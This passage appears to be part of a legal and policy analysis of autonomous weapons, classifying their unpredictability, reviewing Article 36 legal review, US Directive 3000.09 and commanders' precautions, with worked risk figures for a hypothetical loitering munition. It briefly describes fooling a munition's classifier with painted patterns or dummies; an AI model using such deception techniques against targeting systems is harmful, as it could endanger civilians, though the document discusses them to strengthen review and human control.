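Some cases seem to belong to more than one kind. One way to sort them is to imagine testers recreating the incident on a range, knowing every detail of the scene. If the weapon performs worse there than it did in its original trials, the problem is at least partly technical. If it does what the testers would expect in that scene, the problem is operational, because the surprise came from not knowing what the weapon would meet.

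Suppose an enemy paints a pattern on a tank that makes a munition's software classify it as a bus. The software would make the same mistake on a test range, so the weakness is technical. Whether the enemy has painted any tanks in the search area is an operational question. Engineers can retrain the software on the pattern, and a commander can use reconnaissance to find the painted tanks.

If an inflatable dummy gives the same sensor readings as a tank, the software correctly matches it to the target profile, so retraining on the same kind of data won't help. The army needs a different sensor or someone who can look at the object more closely.

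Disguising a tank can also put civilians at greater risk, even if the software still recognises civilian vehicles just as well. In the earlier example with one tank and 20 civilian vehicles, disguising the tank would raise the chance of a wrongful attack from about 9% to 18%, because the munition would miss the tank and go on to assess every vehicle. The technical failure changes what the weapon does next, which makes the outcome worse.

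The unpredictability of a system that keeps learning in the field is also partly technical and partly operational. It is technical because the system's software changes, so its performance may depart from its test results. It is operational because the system's actions depend on what it has met on previous missions as well as on the current one. If one of two identical reusable drones spent a month over farmland and the other a month over a city, they might then respond differently to the same truck. Someone with the original software and a complete record of what each drone had sensed could in principle reconstruct how the difference arose, but a commander in the field could not.

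The technical remedy is to freeze the software or test each new version. Testing requires many more flights if every drone learns separately. A 1% bound requires 300 clean flights per version, so 100 drones that had all learned different things would need 30,000. Shorter missions and smaller areas would limit what each drone could learn from, but they would not show whether what it learned was sound.

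People who agree on all the facts of a swarm's failure can still classify it differently, because the classification depends on what they count as the system. In the earlier example, 20 munitions that would each pass a trial alone follow one another into a mistaken attack. If the system is the whole swarm, the failure is technical, because the testers never tested the munitions as a group. If the system is one munition, the failure is operational, because the munition is responding to the other 19, which are part of its surroundings.

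This choice affects the remedy. Testing the whole swarm might reveal the problem, but testers would also have to try smaller groups, because a swarm may lose members in battle. A rule that no more than three munitions may attack one object would limit the damage even if nobody had found the cause. If the interaction is with an enemy's machines, commanders have to rely mainly on such limits.

### Other ways to explain the failures

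Kwik attributes the uncertainty of military AI to two sources. Algorithmic uncertainty comes from software whose reasoning people cannot fully follow. Environmental uncertainty comes from the variety of inputs that a battlefield and the enemy on it can present. The two make each other worse, because a more varied setting is more likely to trigger an unknown failure.

These sources don't correspond exactly to technical and operational unpredictability. A munition that recognises tanks poorly in the desert has a technical problem, but it comes from both the software and the landscape. Kwik classifies uncertainty by its source, while Holland Michel classifies it by what people cannot foresee. Kwik's approach is more helpful for deciding whether to change the software or restrict the setting. It also explains the disguised tank, since the enemy changes the environment to exploit the algorithm.

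Kwik also distinguishes uncertainties that armies can reduce from those they must accept if they use the weapon. For example, they can freeze a model, but they cannot make an enemy behave predictably. His account is less useful for judging effects, because two munitions with the same software and surroundings have the same algorithmic and environmental uncertainty even if one carries a 0.5 kg warhead and the other 20 kg.

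The Oxford philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo and her colleagues use a broader concept in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (2022). Their "predictability problem" is whether people can foresee what an AI system will do when they deploy it, and it covers both correct and incorrect outputs. Accident inquiries tend to miss correct outputs. The Patriots' nine engagements of Iraqi missiles all appear to have succeeded, so nobody had reason to investigate whether the crews could have anticipated the system's actions.

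A correct output can still be dangerous, as in Scharre's example of a drone that might start a war by destroying the right kind of radar. Holland Michel's operational unpredictability also covers correct actions. His division has the advantage of separating an unexpected action from its effects, whereas the predictability problem alone does not show a commander whether to worry about the software, the surroundings or the people near the target.

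Charles Perrow's 1984 theory of normal accidents explains how small failures combine in systems that are complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways operators may not see, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure quickly causes another. Perrow developed it from cases such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A leaking seal led to the shutdown of two pumps, a repair tag hid the indicator for a closed valve, and another valve stuck open while its indicator failed. Scharre recounts that the first failures and automatic responses took 13 seconds, but the operators did not discover the stuck valve for two hours and 20 minutes.

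Scharre applies the theory to the Patriots, describing the Tornado's loss as the simultaneous failure of three independent safeguards: the computer's classification, the IFF and the human operator. If each safeguard failed once in 100 times and the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a million. The Defense Science Board estimated that the Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even this rare combination might have occurred more than once.

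However, the safeguards were not independent. The British inquiry found that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the misclassification, so the IFF failure weakened two safeguards. The crew had been trained to trust the computer, which weakened the third. In the same example, if an IFF failure always caused a misclassification and the crew accepted half of the computer's mistakes, the combined failure rate would be one in 200 instead of one in a million. The real rate was far lower, partly because an aircraft also had to follow a flight path that matched the criteria. But the Tornado's loss was less of a coincidence than Scharre's description suggests.

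The F/A-18 case fits Perrow's theory better, at least in Hawley's account. Interference, an automatic mode and an ordinary order combined in a way the people involved did not expect, and the missile launched before they understood what was happening. The theory also explains how a swarm of munitions can fail as a group even when each one works properly. Holland Michel's division largely leaves out how quickly one problem leads to another, although this determines whether anyone has time to intervene. But Perrow's theory does little to explain the unpredictability of a landmine, which is a simple device with few interacting parts, even though nobody can foresee its victims.

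Scharre concludes that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable given enough use. This is plausible for accidents in general, but it can make a particular accident seem less preventable than it was. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that Perrow's followers pay too much attention to weapons already in service and too little to how armies buy and design them. It cites a study of military aviation accidents that found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions came at the concept stage. Contractors often consult soldiers only near the end, when changes are expensive. Hawley recalled that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and that the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

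The strongest example in *Machine Failing* is the failure of a Patriot system in 1991 to intercept an Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error had made the system's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. The failure was technically unpredictable to the crew, although the specialists already knew of this failure mode. Until the new software arrived, the crew could have avoided the failure by restarting the computer regularly.

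## How does each kind undermine legal review?

At Dhahran, the crew was unaware of a failure mode that specialists knew about. A legal review can help a state gather such knowledge before its forces use a weapon, because the lawyers have to find out what the weapon will do and how it may go wrong. The lawyers depend on engineers and testers, and each kind of unpredictability limits what those specialists can tell them.

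### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers apply this narrowly, because soldiers can commit a crime with any weapon, even a rifle that every army considers lawful, and reviewing every possible use would be endless. Under the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations that Kwik quotes, reviewers judge a weapon by its "normal expected use" at the time of the review. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, describes a similar standard in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). Reviewers need only consider the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon, but the state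 needs new legal advice if the intended use changes.

The duty binds only the protocol's parties. The United States, Israel and Turkey, whose companies make the Phalanx, the Harpy and the Kargu-2, have not joined, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Kwik sees growing agreement that customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed, requires every state to ensure that its forces can use a weapon lawfully. Lawyers often consider this duty less extensive than the one in Article 36. *Algorithmic fog of war*, a legal article on AI whose workings people cannot follow, adds that a weapon which is indiscriminate by nature is unlawful for every state, even one with no duty to review it.

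Compliance seems poor. Kwik describes implementation as generally low, and few states reveal enough for outsiders to tell how often they review a weapon before adopting it. This secrecy makes the evidence hard to interpret, because a state that publishes nothing may still conduct careful reviews. Britain, Belgium and Australia have published their procedures, but these don't show how strictly officials apply them to a particular weapon.

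Reviewers work largely from a description of the weapon, a plan for its use and a test report. For shells, bombs and missiles, the test report can concentrate on how often and how far they stray and how large an area they affect. A learned classifier's errors are harder to summarise this way.

### When is a weapon indiscriminate by nature?

Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and its definition of them includes a two-part test for weapons. A weapon fails if its users cannot aim it at a specific military objective, or if they cannot limit its effects as the law requires. A germ that spreads from person to person would fail the second part even if a soldier could release it inside an enemy barracks. The International Court of Justice similarly said in 1996 that states must never use weapons that are incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets.

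*Algorithmic fog of war* gives the example of the M-87 Orkan, a rocket system that Croatian Serb forces used against Zagreb in 1995. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in 2007 that the Orkan could not hit specific targets in the city. The judges considered the rocket's wide scatter and the long range at which the forces had fired it. Their reasoning leaves open whether it would also be too inaccurate at short range against a large army camp in open country, so even a judgment about a weapon's nature depends partly on how people use it.

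Lawyers disagree about how much unpredictability the test allows. On a strict view, a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will perform in an unforeseeable way. On a more lenient view, reviewers should judge its overall performance, and an isolated malfunction does not make it unlawful. Ordinary artillery could pass the test on both views, because gunners have measured how its shells scatter. A munition with a learned classifier might pass only on the lenient view, since its users may know roughly how often it fails but not how. Neither view includes a numerical limit, and *Algorithmic fog of war* urges states to consider what standard of reliability, perhaps a quantitative one, they would accept for opaque AI.

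### Relying on test results

Technical unpredictability makes lawyers' main evidence less reliable. For example, a lawyer would have had good reason to believe the M85's published failure rate, but the rate proved far too low at the sites studied in Lebanon.

For AI, Boothby wants testers to reproduce the kinds, sources and quantities of data that the system will receive, as well as the tasks it will perform. They should also check that it will reliably warn its operator when it is not working as designed. These requirements are sensible, although a munition operating alone may have no operator to warn. Boothby also says that testers need a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system go wrong, including bias, hacking and corrupted software, and must test for each one. Testers can list general causes but not every specific trigger, such as the clothing pattern that the drones in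 Kwik's example misread.

Vincent Boulanin and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warned in 2020 that online learning, in which a model keeps changing after approval, could make a legal review invalid as soon as anyone used the system. Kwik considers this overstated, but he agrees that it is unclear when gradual changes should require a new review. Thousands of small adjustments to a model's weights are a less obvious change than a new warhead.

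Suppose a state requires a new review only if an update raises the software's error rate by more than a tenth. The rate starts at 1%, and each monthly update raises it by a twentieth. No single update triggers a review, yet after two years the error rate is 3.2%. The state can avoid this by comparing each version with the one its lawyers approved rather than the previous month's. The second update would then trigger a review. Testers would still need a great many trials to detect such small differences.

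### Situations that nobody can list

Operational unpredictability prevents reviewers from listing the situations in which a searching weapon will have to act, even if its software never changes. Reviewers instead describe a range of conditions, such as a type of terrain, a maximum area and a maximum flight time. The standard of intended use makes this legally acceptable. This approach works best where the conditions are narrow and stable. For example, the Guardium, an Israeli unmanned ground vehicle, was used autonomously only along the border with Gaza, which according to *Algorithmic fog of war* was well mapped and relatively static.

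The standard is much less helpful when a state describes the intended use broadly. "Armoured warfare in Europe", for example, covers both an empty training area and a motorway full of refugees, so a commander can infer less from the lawyers' approval about using the weapon in a particular place. A review may also take place years before a war, when nobody knows where the fighting will be or how the enemy will disguise its vehicles.

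Reviewers can also overlook situations if they examine only the software that selects targets. *Algorithmic fog of war* argues that they must also consider a weapon's other functions, since navigation or communication may affect whom it harms, as with the ground robot that does damage by driving through a village. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) propose that developers keep a database with an entry for each autonomous function in a weapon. The entry would record the function's intended uses, programming techniques, known risks, interactions with the weapon's other functions, and what people should watch for at each stage from design to deployment.

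One example is a weapon that recognises faces, postures or behaviour. Its database entry for testing covers whether the system can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering, and whether it still works when people change their appearance. These questions could help a lawyer notice missing evidence. A database would also make it easier to see what needs rechecking when engineers replace one part of a weapon. But it would contain only the risks that people have thought of, and two functions with harmless entries may still interact badly.

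### Can anyone limit the effects?

Outcome unpredictability bears directly on the two-part test for indiscriminate weapons, in which lawyers must establish whether commanders could aim the weapon and limit its effects at all. Lawyers do not have to predict the harm from every future attack, since commanders will judge proportionality when they plan one.

The hypothetical loitering munition, which searches 100 km² for armoured vehicles, seems to pass the second part because its explosion affects only a small area and it can attack only once. The first part is more difficult. On one reading, the munition can be aimed at a specific military objective because its software guides it to an armoured vehicle. On another, its user has aimed it at a large square of countryside without choosing a specific objective. Armed forces have owned anti-radar munitions for decades, which suggests that some governments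 accept the first reading, although owning these munitions is not the same as using them autonomously.

If the first reading is right, the munition's aim depends on its classifier. A high error rate would then be a legal problem as well as a technical defect, because people could not reliably aim the weapon at a military objective. The second reading would make the munition unlawful even with perfect software, which may be why states that own such weapons are unlikely to adopt it.

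The review should also consider how many munitions the army plans to launch at once, because a shared flaw could affect them all.

### The munition under review

Suppose the testers give a lawyer the record of 300 flights without a wrongful attack, and the munition passed five civilian vehicles on each flight. If those 1,500 encounters were independent tests, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.2% per vehicle. The lawyer can use this figure with the traffic densities from the earlier example to compare several proposed uses.

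| Proposed use | What the trials support | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Desert like the test range, with no civilian traffic | Practically no risk to civilian vehicles | Approve for this use |
| Similar country with light traffic, 25 km² for 30 minutes | Wrongful attacks on up to about 1.5% of flights | Approve with these limits |
| The same country, 100 km² for two hours | Wrongful attacks on up to about 8% of flights | Refuse, or ask for tighter limits and more trials |
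| A town with 1,000 civilian vehicles | No trials in towns; up to 86% even at the range's error rate | Refuse |
| Any of these places, with software that learns in flight | The trials may not describe the software in use | Refuse until engineers freeze it |

The same clean record supports very different decisions because the munition meets more civilian vehicles in some places than in others.

No legal rule makes 1.5% acceptable and 8% unacceptable. A lawyer might compare the munition with the artillery the army would otherwise fire at the same tanks. Boothby expects states to treat the trustworthiness of AI as a matter of degree and suggests that they may need to set thresholds for different uses, which testers could then apply. He imagines a scale from zero to ten, with ten required for a decision to use a nuclear weapon. Such a scale would at least stop each lawyer from inventing their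 own standard, but a score is useful only if people agree on what it measures, and nobody has yet defined the points on this scale.

In the second row, approval depends on conditions that soldiers must be able to check. "No more than eight civilian vehicles" is a poor condition because nobody knows before launch how many will drive into the square. Better conditions are a maximum area, a maximum flight time, a type of terrain, a software version and a recent reconnaissance flight. Engineers can build the area and time limits into the munition. Written advice alone may not last, as the US Army found with the Patriot's automatic mode.

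The lawyer refused the munition for towns because there is too little evidence for that intended use, and the army can ask again after it has run trials there. The refusal does not mean that the munition is indiscriminate by nature. A finding that it could not be aimed anywhere would end the programme.

### Reviewing a weapon more than once

A state that reviews a weapon only when it is about to buy it has little time to correct it. Many lawyers therefore recommend a review at each main decision, starting when the weapon is still a design and engineers can change it cheaply or abandon it. Britain conducts its reviews at key milestones. In *Combat Code Compliance*, a doctoral thesis on AI for targeting, Afina (2024) treats an even earlier step, the choice of training data, as an important opportunity to make a system comply with the law. A lawyer who asks about the data before training might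 notice that the photographs include no tanks with their engines off. That omission is much harder to spot once the system has passed its trials.

States can also review a weapon again after a change. Australia does so when it adapts or modifies a weapon, and Britain does so when a system's use or capability changes in any way. Freezing the model makes such rules easier to apply, because engineers then know exactly when they have changed it.

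These measures would have done little about the drones that misread clothing. The fault was there from the start, so freezing the software would have preserved it. Neither the software nor the way local people dressed had changed, but people had learned about the fault. Kwik calls this an "epistemic transformation", a change in what people know, and argues that most rules on renewed review respond only to changes in the weapon or its use. A Belgian rule comes closer to covering this case because it requires a new evaluation if relevant information emerges after the lawyers have finished. Kwik cites it as a rule for weapons still in development, but its wording might also cover reports from the battlefield.

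Kwik proposes iterative review, which he compares to practices in commercial software and the certification of drugs. The lawyers' first approval is provisional and records only what they could reasonably believe on the evidence available. The lawyers continue their review after the weapon enters service. Officials collect data on its use instead of waiting for complaints, and they can change the approval immediately if the data reveal a problem.

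Kwik thinks lawyers would probably not withdraw approval for the drones altogether, because the fault is so rare. They could instead forbid flights in regions where clothing with distinctive patterns is common. But he considers it reasonable to withdraw approval for the language model that gave worse advice when officers sounded rushed. The army could tell officers to avoid certain words, but a model that responds to urgency may also respond to anger or desperation, and nobody knows how.

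He acknowledges that Article 36 does not clearly require iterative review, because it mentions only study, development, acquisition and adoption. He presents iterative review as good practice and as something the law ought to require. It would be slow, and also expensive, especially for small states. The drones in his example make their mistakes over a single month, and the lawyers might need longer than that to revise an approval, so units would have to warn one another and restrict the drones in the meantime.

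The proposal also depends on armies learning whom they have hit. Kwik cites research by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who found that American assessments after strikes were often incomplete and rarely considered harm to civilians. He suggests that weapons could record their inputs and outputs, like an airliner's flight recorder. A munition that destroys itself would have to transmit the record before impact, which would be difficult under jamming and might reveal its position.

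A more basic objection to iterative review is that it accepts that civilians may die before anyone discovers a fault, and unlike participants in a drug trial, they have not agreed to take part. Kwik answers that such faults will occur in any case, and that the usual alternative is to dismiss each one as an accident and let it happen again. This is a good reason to keep reviewing weapons that an army already uses, but it does not justify approving a weapon on thin evidence and expecting to gather the rest during the war.

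### US Directive 3000.09

The best-known national policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It was meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The directive listed causes of such failures including human error, coding errors, lost communications and enemy cyber attacks, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. Garamone (2023) wrote in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, a report for the department, that the January 2023 revision had not changed the core of the policy.

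The directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic tests. Its aims correspond quite closely to the three kinds of unpredictability, although it does not use those terms. A weapon should function as anticipated in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, which limits technical unpredictability. It should complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or request further instructions, which limits operational unpredictability. It should also be robust enough to keep the consequences of a failure small, which limits outcome unpredictability.

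Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The exemptions include some operator-supervised defences that protect crewed bases or ships from sudden attacks. A Patriot battery guarding a base would probably qualify, despite the system's record.

Under the directive's rule on changes, which Kwik quotes, a variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if it differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the countermeasures the Pentagon expects from an enemy. The rule covers more than software, so an unchanged munition might need a new review if the army decided to use it in towns. But officials must still decide how many small changes add up to a substantial one, and the rule does not clearly cover a newly discovered fault in an unchanged weapon.

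In a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest one whose contents are known. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* places the order in the context of the Pentagon's earlier demand that companies accept "any lawful use" of their models, which suggested that the Pentagon would reconsider its previous restraints.

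Revising the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons could change which systems officials review as well as how they review them. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. CSIS proposes a larger change that would treat the whole chain of software leading to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. That could extend review to programs that only advise people on targets. Lawyers still disagree about whether Article 36 covers such programs.

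The Pentagon has also tried to speed up approvals for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces an official announcement of a memorandum to this effect. Under the memorandum, legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the necessary information. Officials should use earlier test data for comparable decisions, and may give conditional or temporary approval if testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable. They should not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. In November 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a correction to what appears to be the same memorandum, so some of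 these terms may have changed.

Ten days may be enough to review a radio jammer that the army has already tested at a similar base, and sharing completed reviews avoids repetition. The risk is that an official may judge two airfields "comparable" when a learned classifier performs well at one and badly at the other because of the local birds. Lawyers cannot discover this if they can only read old test results.

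### Can a lawyer approve what nobody can explain?

Some lawyers think existing law is adequate if states test their weapons rigorously. They argue that autonomous functions do not change a state's obligations and that no weapon has ever been accurate all the time. Others believe that rigorous testing cannot be enough for certain systems. The office of the US Air Force's chief scientist wrote in 2015 that autonomous software has too many possible states for anyone to test them all. The ICRC considers a weapon that can set its own goals unlawful by its nature, which would mean that no such weapon could pass a legal review.

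The chief scientist's office is right about exhaustive testing, but legal review has never required it. Lawyers need a sound reason to expect a weapon to behave in its intended conditions as it did in trials. They may have such a reason for a classifier that is no longer updated and is used over a mapped stretch of desert. A weapon that can choose new tasks and go anywhere has no definite "normal expected use" to test, and more trials would not define one.

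After a legal conference held by US Cyber Command in April 2026, Boothby asked whether test results are sufficient if nobody knows how the system reaches its answers. It might have reached the right answers through faulty reasoning that could later lead to a disastrous mistake. He also asked about several AI systems that pass their results to one another. *Algorithmic fog of war* had already warned that people may be unable to understand such a combination even if they understand each system in it.

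Boothby accepts that people also make mistakes they cannot always explain, but he thinks that people can usually identify, understand and learn from a human error, while the cause of an AI error may remain hidden. The difference is real but less sharp than he suggests. The Patriot did not use machine learning, yet there are still two conflicting official explanations for the loss of the F/A-18 it shot down in 2003.

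Boothby does not conclude that unexplained systems are always unlawful. He notes that such a rule could prohibit capabilities that armies will soon have, and he expects a state fighting for its survival to pursue them anyway, though this does not show that the law permits them. *Algorithmic fog of war* argues more firmly that a state probably could not use fully opaque AI without breaking the law. But it also accepts that a commander may need to know only how a system responds to different inputs, not how its calculations work, and testers can study those responses even in a very opaque model. The argument is therefore weaker against a weapon that a state has tested thoroughly but cannot explain than against one it has hardly examined.

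The two-part test doesn't require an explanation of how the weapon's software works. It concerns whether people can aim the weapon and limit its effects, and test results may be enough to show that they can. Explanations matter mainly when lawyers have to decide whether those results apply to conditions that weren't tested. For example, the classifier that had learned to find hot engines instead of tanks passed every trial, so a lawyer with only the test results might approve it for a road with civilian traffic. An engineer who could show what the software responds to would give the lawyer a reason to refuse. But explanations of opaque models can be wrong, so the lawyer should also ask for a trial with a parked tank whose engine is cold and a bus whose engine is hot.

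## How does each kind undermine human control?

Lawyers approve a weapon for a range of conditions, often years before a war. A commander must then decide whether to use it in a particular place on a particular day. For most weapons, that decision includes the target. A howitzer crew know which building they are about to shell and can hold their fire if a bus stops outside it. A commander who sends a loitering munition to search for armoured vehicles has the same legal duties, but must carry them out before anyone knows which vehicle it will attack, or where and when.

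### What a commander has to know

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the precautions an attacker must take. Each one presupposes some knowledge of the attack.

| Duty under Article 57 | What the commander needs to know | What is missing for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | What the target is | Which vehicle it will attack, and whether its software will be right |
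| Choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm | How the available weapons compare | Its error rate in this place |
| Refrain from attacks that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm | Who is near the target, and what destroying it would achieve | The place and time of the explosion |
| Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful | What is happening at the target | A live picture, unless the munition sends one |
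| Warn civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | Where the attack will fall | Anything more exact than the search area |
| Where several objectives offer a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least | Where each objective is | Control over which one it finds first |

The last duty applies to the two tanks in the earlier example, one under trees and one beside a clinic. If destroying either would bring a similar advantage, a pilot who knows about both must attack the one under the trees, but the munition attacks whichever comes into view first.

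None of these duties requires certainty. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, explains that verification is a duty to make an effort, not to guarantee a result. Commanders must use the most effective reconnaissance reasonably available, look for more information if they are in doubt, and update their information if time passes between the decision and the attack.

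People acting in haste can fail in these duties even when they choose every target. Quéguiner cites Human Rights Watch, which found that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American estimates of civilian harm usually worked fairly well for strikes planned in advance but not for targets that appeared suddenly. Even a hurried crew, however, has a particular target to assess.

### The gap between activation and attack

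Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, and whether several strikes by one weapon are one attack or many. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and strikes something, and that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon. Its main reason is that people have to make the legal assessment, and activation is their last chance to do so. It also cites a 1996 protocol on landmines, which has several rules that apply from the moment someone lays a mine.

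On this view, the commander must be satisfied before launch that every possible strike would be lawful, anywhere in the search area and at any point in the flight, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

Information about a search area can go out of date within minutes, while the munition flies for two hours. Suppose a reconnaissance drone finds no civilian vehicles in the munition's 100 km² search area just before launch, and ten an hour normally drive in. If they arrive at random, there is an even chance that at least one will enter within about four minutes. For a square of 25 km², with five arrivals an hour, it takes about eight minutes to reach the same chance.

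The rule about every possible strike matters most when the possible strikes differ widely. Suppose an area contains ten tanks, nine in open country and one beside a clinic, and the munition is equally likely to find any of them first. Striking the tank beside the clinic would kill ten patients, so the average is one civilian death per launch. A commander might think one death proportionate to destroying a tank, but not ten deaths. The launch would be lawful if the law allowed commanders to average the possible strikes, but under the ICRC's reading it is unlawful unless the commander can keep the munition away from the clinic.

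Averaging has some merit, because the proportionality rule concerns the harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause, and no artillery crew can promise that a stray shell will not hit a clinic. But a stray shell is a malfunction or rare bad luck, whereas the munition would kill the patients by working as designed. The ICRC's reading is better when the commander knows about the tank or could easily have found it. It would be too strict if it covered every conceivable software fault, but it remains workable because it is limited to what is "reasonably foreseeable".

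### What each kind takes away

Technical unpredictability deprives commanders of grounds for trusting a weapon. The ICRC draws a comparison with precision-guided bombs, whose crews know that smoke may defeat laser guidance and that GPS guidance is vulnerable to false signals. The user of an autonomous weapon needs similar knowledge of its sensors and target profile, and of how darkness, weather or enemy deception may affect them. A commander operating in snow lacks that knowledge if the weapon's makers tested it only in desert. The ICRC calls using a weapon without this knowledge "tantamount to blind firing".

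Operational unpredictability means that the people using a weapon don't know what it will do next, even if its software never makes a mistake. This matters more when the target's legal status is less stable. A tank is a military objective by its nature and will usually still be one in two hours. A lorry that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while the army is using it that way. Even if the munition recognises that model of lorry perfectly, the lorry may be carrying a family by the time the munition finds it.

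A person's status can change within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands. In sensor data, his movements may look much like those of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire. States also have no single agreed sign of surrender. Some regard a white flag as a surrender, and others only as a request to talk. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

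A commander who cannot foresee the outcome of an attack cannot reliably estimate the civilian harm or the military advantage, which the proportionality test compares. Civilian harm includes both immediate casualties and indirect effects, such as the loss of power or water when an attack damages a cable or a water main. Military advantage depends on the circumstances. Destroying a tank on its way to a battle may bring a considerable advantage, but destroying it after its crew have abandoned it may bring none.

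Some states hold that commanders should judge the advantage of an attack as a whole, not strike by strike. The ICRC accepts this where the strikes belong together. If an air force launches anti-radar munitions as part of an assault on an enemy's air defences, the commander may consider what each strike contributes to the assault. But the attack must have defined limits. A commander could not send out munitions for a month and count every tank they happened to destroy as part of one advantage.

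### Limits on where and how the weapon searches

Commanders can reduce operational and outcome unpredictability by limiting what the weapon may encounter. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* lists limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces use the weapon. The table uses the earlier traffic figures to estimate the effect of some of these limits on the munition. It gives the chance that the munition attacks a civilian vehicle if it finds no tank that would end its search.

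| Search | Error rate of 1% per vehicle | Error rate of 5% per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km² for two hours | 33% | 86% |
| 25 km² for two hours | 14% | 53% |
| 25 km² for 15 minutes | 6% | 27% |
| Any area with no civilian vehicles | 0% | 0% |

These limits on use can partly make up for not knowing the software's error rate, although they don't make the software more accurate. If a commander knows only that the rate is between 1% and 5%, the risk is between 33% and 86% on the longest search, but between 6% and 27% on the shortest. In the last row, the error rate makes no difference to civilian traffic, though it may still matter to a friendly patrol.

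Militaries already rely heavily on such limits. According to the ICRC, they use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and a person supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. These conditions are easier to meet with a ship's gun than with a munition that seeks out tanks, since tank crews have good reason to hide in towns.

The limits also make the munition less useful. If a single tank is equally likely to be anywhere in the 100 km², a search of 25 km² will miss it three times out of four. For a search of a small area to have a good chance of success, the commander needs good intelligence about where the tank is, and if that intelligence is good enough, the commander could send an ordinary guided missile instead. Tight limits therefore make the munition safer partly by confining it to situations where it doesn't need to be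 autonomous.

A narrower target profile reduces both the range of targets and the number of false matches. Programming a munition to attack only one type of tank might prevent it from attacking a fire engine, but would not stop it from attacking a tank of that type beside a clinic. Limiting the area in which the munition can attack could prevent this if the commander knows the clinic is there and can exclude the ground around it.

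### What training and explanations can do

Training makes an operator's expectations more accurate. Kayser and Pletsch compare the user of an autonomous weapon to a driver, who needs to know what the pedals do but not how combustion works. The campaign group Article 36 argues that a commander must know what falls within the target profile, including objects nobody intends to hit, but does not need to be a programmer.

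The most useful thing to learn about the munition might be that its software responds to hot engines. An operator who knew this would expect trouble on a road with buses and could keep the munition away from it. The software would be no better, but the operator could foresee its failures more easily. The operator still would not know which vehicle the munition would attack on a given night.

Engineers can also add explanations to the operator's screen, for example by marking the part of an image that led to a match. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, considers such efforts important but warns that they complicate the operator's work and can weaken human control. An operator with 20 seconds to stop an attack may be worse off with three panels of explanation than with one clear picture.

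Neither training nor explanation can prepare anyone for the unforeseeable failures that Holland Michel (2021) described in *Known Unknowns*. Instructors can tell operators to expect surprises, which may make them more careful, but cannot tell them what to look for.

### Is there time to stop an attack?

An operator who can stop the weapon can catch mistakes of any kind, including ones nobody foresaw, but only if someone notices them in time to act. Suppose the munition starts its dive 1,000 m from its target and flies at 50 m/s, which gives the operator 20 seconds. Suppose also that the picture and alert take 3 seconds to arrive, the operator takes 5 to turn to the right screen and 8 to decide what the vehicle is, and the order to abort takes 2 to send and carry out. The attack then stops with 2 seconds to spare. If a second munition under the same operator begins its dive 5 seconds after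 the first, the operator can't properly check both.

Designers could give the operator more time by making the munition circle before it dives, though the tank might then escape. They could also make the munition wait for the operator's approval. It would then do nothing if jamming cut the link, so an army that expects jamming may prefer a munition that attacks unless someone objects. A munition that needs approval for every attack is also no longer an autonomous weapon.

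The ICRC argues that a weapon's speed cannot excuse its user from taking precautions. If another available weapon would let a person intervene in time and so reduce civilian harm, the commander may have to use that one. For weapons that nobody can supervise, the ICRC wants a mechanism that destroys or disables them, with a backup that switches them off. These mechanisms limit how long a weapon remains dangerous, but they don't protect people who encounter it before then.

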